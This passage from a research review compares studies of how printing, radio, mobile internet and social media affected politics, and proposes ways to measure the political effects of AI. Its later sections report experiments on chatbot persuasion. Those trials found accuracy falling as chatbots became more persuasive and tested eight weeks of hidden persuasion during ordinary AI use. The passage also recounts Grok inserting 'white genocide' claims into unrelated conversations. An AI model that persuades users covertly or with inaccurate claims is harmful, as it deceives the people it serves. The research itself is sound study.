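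Historical accounts suggest the censors had limited control. By the seventeenth century it was widely accepted that they could no longer suppress literature outright, as Cairns (2022) explains in *The Index of Prohibited Books makes a fine reading list*, a review of Robin Vose's history of the Index. Oxford librarians used the Index to find Protestant scholarship worth collecting, according to *The New York Review of Books*. Partial control could still have discouraged Italian authors, who had more to fear from the censors than foreign buyers did.

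### Protestant censorship

Protestant authorities censored too. Kaufmann (2026), in *Zensur in der frühen Reformationszeit*, shows that even leading Wittenberg reformers supported measures to silence opponents in their own camp. Augsburg, Nuremberg and Strasbourg differed widely in how they censored and how strictly. Hanseatic cities also acted against the spread of Reformation literature.

Comparing Catholic and Protestant cities therefore doesn't compare places with and without censorship. Local rules also make it harder to measure public opinion from printed books. If a city's printers stopped publishing Catholic works after the council turned Protestant, their customers may have changed their minds, or the council may have banned the works.

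### Why the Ottoman Empire printed so little

The Ottoman Empire had access to printing technology, but its rulers did not authorise a press for Turkish in Arabic script until 1727. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. The Ottomans adopted gunpowder weapons quickly, so a general dislike of foreign inventions cannot explain the delay.

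Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that Ottoman sultans restricted printing to protect their legitimacy. Taxes are cheaper to collect when subjects regard the ruler as legitimate. The sultans relied on Muslim religious scholars for this legitimacy, and the scholars' influence depended partly on their control of religious learning, which mass printing threatened. In the model, a ruler restricts a technology when the revenue lost through weaker legitimacy exceeds the revenue gained from using it. Cannons strengthened the sultans without weakening the scholars, so the sultans had no such reason to restrict them.

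The researchers argue that European rulers depended less on religious approval than Ottoman rulers did, and so had less to lose from printing. By the eighteenth century, Ottoman rulers had other sources of support too. When they permitted İbrahim Müteferrika and a partner to print in 1727, they still excluded religious works. This exclusion fits the theory well, but the argument is a formal model illustrated with history, and it can't be tested statistically on a single empire.

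Historians also dispute whether the Ottoman sultans banned printing. The usual account cites decrees of 1485 and 1515, but Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), finds no firm evidence for them and traces the story largely to European writers. A decree of 1588 protected merchants who imported printed books in Arabic, which is hard to reconcile with a total ban on print.

Weak demand could explain much of the delay. The empire had many skilled copyists, and readers valued handwritten books. Arabic type was also difficult to make because the letters join and change shape. Müteferrika's press issued only 17 titles before it stopped in the 1740s, so legal permission alone did not create a large book trade. Restrictions could also have kept demand low by keeping readers from getting used to cheap books. The case shows that an available technology may go largely unused for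 centuries, but not what Ottoman politics would have looked like with thousands of printed pamphlets.

### How the Reformation enriched secular rulers

In the Holy Roman Empire, many rulers gained from the upheaval that print had helped to spread. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018) also assume in *Religious Competition and Reallocation* that rulers need religious approval. Before 1517, only the Catholic Church could give it, and the Church received land, money and privileges in return. Protestant reformers offered approval in return for less, so rulers could keep more for themselves.

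The researchers tracked monasteries, university graduates and building projects in German-speaking lands before and after 1517. Secular lords acquired great wealth from closed monasteries, mainly in Protestant territories. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took secular jobs, especially in administration, and students moved from theology towards subjects that prepared them for such work. New construction shifted from churches to palaces and administrative buildings. These changes came after the Reformation, and the researchers found no earlier economic or cultural differences that explained them.

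Religious revolt gave some princes more money, more trained officials and better buildings to govern from. Catholic rulers could also benefit, because a Church that feared losing them had reason to grant them concessions. The study estimates the effects of the Reformation, and how much of those effects to attribute to printing depends on how far one accepts Rubin's estimates.

### The response is part of the estimate

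A comparison of cities with and without a press measures the result after rulers have reacted. Suppose that, with no reaction, a press would raise a city's chance of turning Protestant by 25 percentage points. Suppose also that a press makes censorship 50 points more likely, and that censorship lowers the chance of reform by 20 points. The comparison will then find an effect of

25 − (0.5 × 20) = 15 points.

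This estimate is correct for presses under those rulers. The same technology would have had an effect of 5 points if every ruler had censored only the cities with presses, and 25 points if no ruler had done so. Rulers' responses can also increase the effect. For example, a prince who hoped to seize monastery land had a reason to protect Protestant printers.

Controlling for censorship would not reliably recover the 25 points. Rulers probably censored most where reform looked most likely, so censored cities may have turned Protestant more often than others despite the censorship. The regression would then understate how much censorship held reform back.

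Pamphlets may also have influenced princes who imposed one religion on a whole territory. Rubin's comparisons within regions leave out such territories, so they can miss some of printing's largest political effects, those that came through rulers' decisions.

Researchers could learn more by recording when each city introduced censorship and how strictly it applied the rules. Kaufmann's three imperial cities show that censorship varied. But councils chose their own rules, so a convincing estimate would also need a change in censorship unrelated to local support for reform, such as one caused by the unexpected death of a strict censor.

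## Radio, mobile internet and social media studied by similar methods

Printing is one case, and its records are poor. Researchers who study radio and the internet use similar designs, but they can often calculate which places a signal reached, compare elections a few months apart and survey people about their opinions.

### Control over content

Control of German radio changed while the transmitters stayed in place, so researchers can separate the effect of the technology from that of its content. Until 1929 the stations broadcast mainly concerts, plays and lectures. The Weimar government then introduced pro-government political news and gave the Nazis no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete, and took over the stations.

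Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. They used signal strength to predict the share of households with a radio subscription, and compared changes in the Nazi vote across districts. The table's third column gives the effect of a predicted share 8.2 percentage points higher, and the last column gives the estimated national result if nobody had owned a radio.

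| Election | Political content of radio | Effect on the change in the Nazi vote (points) | Actual Nazi vote (%) | Estimated vote without radio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | For the Weimar government | −1.8 | 18.2 | 22.3 |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | +1.0 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

A fixed difference between districts cannot easily explain why the effect changed direction. Nor can the spread of radio to new districts, because the effect still changes direction when the researchers hold each district's signal strength constant. In 120 placebo regressions on elections before radio carried political news, they found four results significant at the 5 percent level, while chance alone would produce about six.

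The estimate for 1933 is the less secure of the two. During those weeks the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking their opponents' meetings, and this intimidation may have worked better in the well-connected districts that had good reception. The results hold after adjustment for local newspapers, cinemas and Hitler's speeches, but there are no comparable data on how afraid voters were. Because much of Germany is flat, signal strength depended largely on distance from transmitters, which stood near big cities. Zhao's warning about smooth patterns on a map therefore applies here, although comparing districts within 35 electoral regions reduces the problem.

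The last column of the table, like Dittmar's figure for printing's share of city growth, is calculated on the assumption that the technology had no influence on places without it. If radio listeners passed on what they had heard to people in those places, the true national effect was probably larger.

Radio's effect also depended on listeners' existing views. Once the Nazis were firmly in power, radio increased the number of antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. Adena and colleagues found the largest effects in towns with a long history of antisemitism, measured partly by the massacres of Jews in 1348–50. In towns with a sizable Jewish community and no such history, radio reduced both letters and deportations. If broadcasts had only signalled that the state would not punish persecution,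 they should not have reduced either one anywhere, so at least some of the effect must have come from changing people's minds.

A much larger study of the mobile internet also finds that government control of the media matters. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2022) combined maps of expanding third-generation (3G) mobile networks with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, better coverage lowered approval of the government. The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where they censored traditional media. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval instead.

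The researchers attribute this to people using their phones to find out about real corruption. After corruption incidents and the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to see their government as corrupt. In Europe, as 3G spread, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, but the rest of the opposition did not gain.

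The number of respondents makes the result on censorship look more certain than it is. That result depends on differences among 116 countries, and those that censor the internet differ from the others in many ways. People in countries with censorship may also hide their disapproval from interviewers, so the surveys could miss a real loss of support. The evidence from corruption incidents is more convincing because it links a change in opinion to particular news.

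### Signal coverage and listening

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which at least 500,000 Tutsi died, Hutu extremists used the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) to call for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) treated this difference as close to random and compared how many people village courts later prosecuted for violence in the two groups of villages. The courts charged about 77,000 people with organised violence, mainly in militias, and 432,000 with individual violence.

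An increase of one standard deviation in a village's reception of RTLM was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participants in the genocide. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such association. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM. About 6,000 of the additional militia members joined because of reception in their own village, and about 16,000 because of reception in neighbouring villages. A comparison based only on each village's own reception would have missed most of the effect on militias.

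Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that a village's radio reception does not measure how many of its people listened. Rural Africans often carried radios to work or listened in groups, and many Rwandans farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Many people in a village with poor reception on the map could therefore have known what RTLM was broadcasting. Danning worked for a US free-speech organisation, which has an interest in the question, but the evidence he gives supports his objection.

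Errors in the reception map would tend to hide an effect of the broadcasts. Suppose that 80 percent of people heard them in villages mapped as having full reception, and 40 percent in villages mapped as having none. The difference in listening would be 40 percentage points rather than the 100 implied by the map, so the effect of hearing RTLM would be two and a half times what the map suggests. The errors could create a false effect only if they were related to something else that caused violence. Danning suggests that a resettlement programme, which had moved many households to hillsides or valley bottoms, might have produced such a bias, but does not show that it did.

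Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages that were not used to fit the model. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly picks the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the reception data and 64.5 percent without it. This is a reason for caution, but the test is not sensitive to modest causes, because a factor that raises participation by an eighth will seldom change which of two very different villages had more violence.

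Other evidence also suggests that RTLM's role was limited. Hollie Nyseth Brehm later compared communes, which are larger than villages, and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators, most of whom said that local people had recruited them. He also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing, and judged the station's effect "marginal but real". An effect of 10 percent is consistent with that judgement. Yanagizawa-Drott also attributes the spillovers between villages to recruitment in person.

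Adena and colleagues could check whether more German households subscribed to radio where the signal was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength was associated with a 2.8 percentage point higher share of households subscribing in 1930. Studies of printing have no comparable check on readership.

### A founder's classmates and the Russian protests

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines whether VK, the country's dominant social network, made protests more likely. Comparing cities with many and few users would not answer this, because young and educated people may be more likely both to join a network and to protest.

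Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006, just after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and first invited students there to join. They brought in friends and relatives from their home towns. The researchers therefore used the number of students close to Durov's age from each of 625 cities as an instrument for VK use in 2011. They adjusted for the number who were a few years older or younger, so a city's general tendency to send students to Saint Petersburg should not affect the result. This instrument is more persuasive than distance from Mainz, because almost every city sent fewer than 40 students, and numbers that small can vary from year to year by chance.

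"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia" estimates that 10 percent more users of VK, a Russian social network, raised the probability of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. A plain regression gives an increase in probability of only 0.6 points. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities before the network existed, including those at the end of the Soviet Union.

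Three years later, the researchers found that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates. They report the consequences in their 2023 *Online Corrigendum*. The errors had affected two control variables, distance to Moscow and distance to Saint Petersburg. With the right distances, the instrument's link with VK use falls from 0.132 to 0.029 and is no longer significant. The F-statistic drops from 11 to 0.7, far below the usual minimum of 10. Cities with more students of Durov's age still had more protests, with a coefficient of 0.059, but the estimated effect of VK becomes

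0.059 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 2.

Taken literally, the estimate implies that 10 percent more users would raise the chance of a protest by 20 percentage points, but its margin of error is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

Enikolopov and colleagues regard this as a technical fault. The two corrected distances have a correlation of 0.98, so a regression cannot easily separate their effects. Keeping only one of them restores the original results, as does replacing both with driving distances. They prefer the second solution, which makes the first stage stronger than it was in the original article.

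Their own tables are consistent with another explanation, that the instrument partly reflected a geographical pattern in VK use. Near-identical controls do not normally weaken a different variable, and when they do cause problems, they tend to increase its standard error. Here the instrument's standard error fell from 0.052 to 0.040. The two distances also became strong predictors of VK use, with opposite signs. At a given distance from Moscow, cities closer to Saint Petersburg had more users. The link between Durov's fellow students and protests remains after the correction, but the estimate of how much of it came through VK depends on how the researchers measure distance.

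The study also provides evidence on how a network might encourage protest. Cities with more VK users gave the government more votes, and people there were less likely to say beforehand that they were ready to protest. Protests were also less common where users were split between VK and Facebook, although news of the fraud circulated on both. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK helped people who were already dissatisfied to organise. These results rely on much the same instrument, so the correction makes them less certain too.

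The cross-country study *Facebook Causes Protests* (2019) supports the general link with different evidence. It finds no sign that Facebook displaced other political participation. It also finds that people became more likely to say they were free to express their opinions.

People can also organise violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that when hostile posts about refugees became more common on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees increased more in towns where more people used social media. Internet and Facebook outages weakened the link, which is hard to explain if both posts and attacks were just responses to the news. As with German radio, existing attitudes seem to matter. Danning cites a US study by Chan, Ghose and Seamans in which broadband increased racial hate crime only in areas where racism was already more common.

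### When individuals leave Facebook

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose whether to use a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly selected Facebook users to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users' knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, and a measure of their political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations.

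A larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election found even smaller effects. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random subset to leave for six weeks. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. Its effects on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate were all close to zero, with narrow margins of error. Facebook users who left may have voted slightly less for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

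These findings seem to conflict with the place-based studies, but the two designs measure different things. Suppose that a person's support for a new party, in percentage points, is

support = 10 + 1 × own use + 4 × share of the town that uses the platform,

where own use is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else. The second effect arises because users talk to their neighbours and local politicians respond to what is popular online. An experiment that removes a few people from the platform leaves the rest of the town unchanged, so it finds an effect of 1 point. A comparison of a town where everyone uses the platform with a town where nobody does finds 5 points. Both are right. Neither includes changes that reach every town, such as a national party that rewrites its programme to suit the platform.

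The spillovers in Rwanda suggest that such indirect effects can be larger than the direct ones. They can also work in the opposite direction if the platform's opponents organise in response. A gap between the two designs' estimates does not prove that spillovers caused it, because the place-based estimate may be biased.

Experiments that only take a technology away can also understate the effect it had when it arrived. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks keeps the opinions, friends and habits formed over ten years of using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the social network X to a feed chosen by an algorithm or one in chronological order. Turning the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction over seven weeks, while turning it off had no comparable effect. This was partly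 because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

The outcomes also differ. The Facebook experiments mostly measured average attitudes, whereas protests and attacks depend on small minorities. If a platform led one user in 10,000 to join a violent group and changed nobody else, a survey of 20,000 people would not detect the effect.

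### Which findings recur

The finding with the broadest support is that a medium's political effects depend on its content and who controls it. This appears in German radio before and after January 1933, in the contrast between two Rwandan stations, and in the way censorship changes 3G's effect on governments. It also fits the history of print, which carried Luther's attacks on the Church in the 1520s and princes' portraits a century later.

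The evidence that effects are larger where information was scarce is less consistent. The 3G study finds larger effects where governments censor traditional media, and Dittmar and Seabold found a stronger link between competition and reform in towns under feudal lords than in free cities. But VK seems to have increased support for the government in Russia, where television was largely under state control. *Facebook Causes Protests* finds stronger effects in countries where governments are very accountable or hardly accountable, which does not fit a simple rule that effects grow with restriction.

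The direction of the effect on conflict varies between studies. Among those Danning lists, better mobile phone coverage was associated with more violent collective action in Africa but fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. West German television was not associated with protests in East Germany. Phones help rebels coordinate and help civilians inform on them, so their net effect may depend on the conflict.

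*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) examined 496 articles and also found mixed results. Digital media tended to go with more political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and new democracies, but also with lower trust and more populism and polarisation, especially in established democracies. Most of the articles report correlations, so the review contains less evidence about causes than the number of articles suggests.

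### Why published effects are probably too large

Researchers are more likely to write up a striking result, and journals are more likely to accept it. Suppose that 100 teams study a medium whose true effect is 2 percentage points, each with a standard error of 2. About 17 will get a significant positive result, and those 17 estimates will average about 5 points. If journals publish only those, readers will believe the effect is two and a half times its real size, even if no team did anything wrong.

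The null results Danning lists show that the filter is incomplete. The 2020 Facebook experiment is less open to this problem because its researchers fixed their main tests in advance and published results close to zero.

Studies that use an instrument are especially vulnerable because their standard errors are large. In the original VK study, the standard error for the probability of a protest was 0.19, so a positive estimate had to exceed about 0.37, six times the plain estimate of 0.06, to be significant. If the plain estimate were correct, any significant positive result from the instrument would have greatly exaggerated the effect.

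The same arithmetic applies to printing. Dittmar's instrumental estimate for city growth is 0.58, with a standard error of 0.29, so it is just above the 0.57 needed for significance. The ordinary regression gave 0.19. If the true effect were 0.19, this instrument would usually have produced an insignificant estimate, and a paper reporting one would have attracted less attention. The true effect could still be as large as 0.58, and none of this shows that anyone selected the result.

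## Which research designs can be reused to measure AI's political effects

Studies of printing, radio and social media depend on comparing people who got a technology with similar people who did not. Generative AI offers few such comparisons, because anyone with an internet connection can usually try a new chatbot soon after its release. But researchers can randomly assign who talks to a chatbot and what it argues, which is impossible for early printing. These experiments have mostly measured how far one conversation shifts opinions. Very few studies measure how access to AI affects trust, voting or protest across a whole town or country.

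### Distance from the place of invention

Distance from Mainz could predict which cities had a press because printers had to travel. A chatbot released in San Francisco can be available in Stockholm and Oakland at the same time, so distance from AI companies would barely predict chatbot use. If people near those companies did use chatbots more, it would probably be because they are richer and better educated, which also affects how they vote.

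The VK study suggests looking instead for chance differences in who started using the technology. Suppose one university buys chatbot subscriptions for all its students and a similar university does not. Researchers could compare how the two groups' political views change, provided that the purchase had nothing to do with students' politics. Assigning a limited number of subscriptions by lottery would be more convincing. The most likely problem is that students without a subscription can use a free chatbot, so the purchase may change which model students use rather than whether they use AI. Researchers would need usage records from both groups to measure the difference in use.

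### National blocks

Before-and-after comparisons are easier to adapt. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns for about four weeks from 1 April 2023. Everyone in the country officially lost access at once, so the comparison does not depend on who had chosen to adopt it early.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracks more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the code-sharing website GitHub. In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release software, a fall of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. The fall disappeared after those two days. It was the only significant result among eight estimates for the period, so it could be due to chance.

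Many Italians apparently got around the block. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and then subsided. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that interest in VPNs was 20.6 points higher over the working week on a Google index, which does not measure the share of all searches. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, also rose.

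The follow-up found no significant overall effect on programmers' output within a few days of the block, but *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that losing ChatGPT lowered programmers' productivity by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. It used data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, and compared the eight weeks before the block with the four weeks of the block and the four weeks after it. The follow-up also found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, while *Beyond Code* found that beginners' productivity gained the most from having it.

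A longer period can reveal effects that a few days cannot. But if people regained access through VPNs within days, the effect should have faded over the four weeks, not grown. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs and rival chatbots distorted their results and concluded that neither made much difference. Even so, studies of the same block's effect on the same website disagree about its direction, and coding leaves much better records than political opinion does.

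All this research measures programmers' work. No study seems to have used the Italian block to estimate an effect on trust, voting or protest. ChatGPT was less than five months old when the block began, and Kreitmeir and Raschky noted that nobody had reliable data on how widely people used it. If one Italian in twenty lost access, a 10-point effect on each of them would have changed the national average by only half a point.

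### What a study of trust would have to assume

A block today would affect more people, and an invented example shows how researchers could use one. In the blocked country, the share of people who trust their government goes from 48 percent before the block to 50 percent during it. In a comparison country, it goes from 47 to 51 percent. The difference-in-differences estimate is

(50 − 48) − (51 − 47) = −2 percentage points.

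Suppose that only 60 percent of people lost access, because the rest had a VPN or had never used AI. The effect per person cut off is then

−2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ −3.3 percentage points.

To believe this figure, we have to assume that trust would have risen by 4 points in both countries without the block. We also have to assume that the block had no effect in the comparison country or on the other 40 percent, even though they talk to people who lost access. Finally, we have to assume that the block changed trust only by taking the chatbot away. This last assumption is especially doubtful for political outcomes, because people may resent a government that blocks a popular service. If resentment alone lowered trust by 1 point, the loss of access explains only the other point, and the effect per person cut off is −1.7 points.

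The estimate would also be imprecise. With separate surveys of 1,000 people in each country and period, the −2 estimate would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 10,000 people per survey.

Larger surveys would not correct for events that affect only one of the countries. France, a comparison country in both sets of Italian studies, had mass protests over pension reform in the spring of 2023. If the protests lowered French trust in government, a researcher would have concluded that blocking ChatGPT raised trust in Italy. Researchers can check for this problem by repeating the calculation for every other European country as if it had introduced the block. If several of them show changes as large as Italy's, the Italian result is weak evidence that the block had an effect.

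Newer blocks have been narrower. Turkey acted against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025, but Grok was still accessible there when Global Voices published *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesia announced a temporary restriction on 10 January 2026 and that Malaysia also acted, both over sexually explicit deepfakes. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that people in both countries could still reach Grok afterwards, and that the Indonesian block may have covered only the app, not the website. Even a complete block on Grok would leave its rivals available, so researchers could use it to study how Grok's political influence differs from theirs, but not what happens when people have no chatbot.

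### Late releases and late languages

Companies sometimes launch a product in one country months before another, or add a language late. These delays allow the same kind of comparison without the resentment that a block can cause. The comparison is most reliable when the launch date depends on engineering or legal review rather than local demand. If a company launches first where interest in the product is growing fastest, political interest may be growing there too.

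Language differences could be especially useful for studies within a country. Researchers could compare speakers of a minority language with their neighbours before and after a chatbot begins to work well in that language. Both groups would have the same government and elections, so many events that happen at the same time would not bias the comparison. But minority speakers who also read the majority language could have used the chatbot all along, and they are probably younger and better educated than those who couldn't.

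Access also does not guarantee use. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe an experiment by Chen and Yang that gave randomly chosen internet users in China a way around censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information. Their knowledge and political beliefs changed only when the researchers also encouraged them to use that access. A study of a late AI release could therefore find no effect because few people used the product.

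Events in one country can also affect comparison users abroad. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI conversations around the moment the result of the 2024 US presidential election became known. The share of conversations about politics rose both in the United States and abroad, but the positions people took and the emotion they expressed changed mainly among Americans. Using foreign users as the comparison group would therefore underestimate the effect on attention to politics, but would distort the estimate for political positions less.

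### Outages, withdrawn models and changed answers

Chatbot outages are as sudden as the printers' deaths that Dittmar and Seabold used, and Müller and Schwarz have already used Facebook outages in a similar way. But a printer's death changed a town's printing trade for years, whereas a chatbot outage may last only a few hours. Researchers could use an outage to measure effects on things that change quickly, such as the number of political posts, but probably not on settled opinions.

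The main threat to a study of chatbot outages is that users switch to another chatbot. Heavy demand can also cause outages, so they may coincide with major news that affects political behaviour directly. Researchers could use outages in the middle of the night as a placebo test, much as Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of retired printers. If political posting the next day changed as much after those outages as after daytime ones, something other than the loss of the chatbot must explain the result.

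When a company withdraws a model, the change lasts longer. But the company usually offers a replacement, so a study of the withdrawal compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

Sudden changes in what a chatbot tells people may be more useful for studying politics, since evidence from German radio and other media suggests that content matters more than the technology. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). With surveys from before and after, researchers could have compared how opinions changed among Grok's users and users of other chatbots. But journalists covered the episode widely, so users of other chatbots also heard the claims, along with the news that a chatbot had malfunctioned.

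Less obvious changes will go unnoticed unless somebody regularly records what chatbots tell people. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested the political leanings of several models before Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election, using writing tasks that ordinary users might request. It measured the models' output, not its effect on voters. Repeating such tests every week would let researchers date a change in a model's leanings and then look for a change in its users' opinions.

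Researchers could also use chatbots' factual errors to measure their political effects. In a test of seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterms, 14 percent of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*). If a popular chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline in some states and the right one in others, researchers could compare changes in registration among its users between the two groups of states. However, errors are most likely where the rules have just changed, and new rules can themselves affect turnout. A fair comparison would therefore need states that had also changed their rules but for which the chatbot was right.

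### Records of who adopted AI and when

The Reformation network studies had to infer contacts from letters, student lists and maps of trade routes. AI companies know when each account was opened and used, so a model of how AI spreads could use exact dates. But exact dates cannot show whether people adopted AI because their friends did or because they and their friends are similar. A major release can also lead millions of people to start in the same week, which can look like contagion. Researchers could isolate influence by giving subscriptions to randomly chosen people and tracking whether their friends then adopt AI or change their political behaviour.

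Researchers can already use public records to study politicians' own use of AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) uses text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of 12,977 candidates for US office from 2023 to 2025. It estimates how much AI-generated material each campaign produced and in what form, and finds that use was rising and often undisclosed. A diffusion study could test whether candidates begin using AI after their opponents or party allies do. The most likely complication is shared consultants, since one firm may introduce the same software to several campaigns at once.

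Nearly half of US states have laws that ban materially deceptive AI-generated election content or require campaigns to disclose it. Researchers could compare how campaigns changed after each law passed with how they changed over the same period in states without one. However, a state may pass a law because such content is already spreading there, and campaigns may respond by disguising AI content instead of giving it up. The data also cover only what campaigns publish, so estimating an effect on voters would require surveys or election results.

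### Randomised trials of persuasion

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or not, so they don't need an instrumental variable or a historical argument about why some people had access.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. Hause Lin and colleagues ran a similar trial in the United States with more than 2,300 people, using chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes this trial.

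Newer trials measure actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Velez and colleagues compared one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, with eight weeks of hidden persuasion on the same topic during ordinary AI use.

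| Trial | Test | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One conversation about a policy | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | One conversation about a presidential candidate | 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One conversation about a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures in two studies |
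| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income | 0.034 standard deviations |

Most people could have moved slightly without changing their vote, so an average shift of 3 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 3 percent of voters changed sides. Effects were smaller in the presidential trial, probably because people already knew a lot about the candidates. When Lin and colleagues tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the effects exceeded 10 points.

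People who opposed the chatbot's position were often the easiest to persuade. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In the 2025 British trial, the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

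A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained in the British trial, and about a third remained in the US trial. Follow-up surveys like these directly measure how quickly an effect on individuals fades, which the printing studies do not.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. In the British trial, an AI fact-checker validated against professionals rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims, because telling a different model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate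 claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

These 2025 results all come from models now several generations old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, persuasion tournament winners and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. The older results may therefore understate how persuasive a current model can be in conversation.

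### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Opinion surveys may be a poor guide to political action. In the petition trial, the correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Better evidence is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who did.

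If this pattern holds outside trials, AI could increase protest or turnout without changing what the average person believes. That would resemble the finding that VK helped dissatisfied Russians organise. But signing a petition at the end of a paid survey takes little effort and carries little risk, so the result may not apply to demonstrations. Researchers could test whether it applies to turnout by linking a randomised trial to official voting records.

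### Why a large effect in a trial can be small in an election

Persuasion trials measure the effect of talking to a chatbot that is trying to persuade someone. The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such conversations, how much of the effect lasts until they vote, and whether other influences counteract it.

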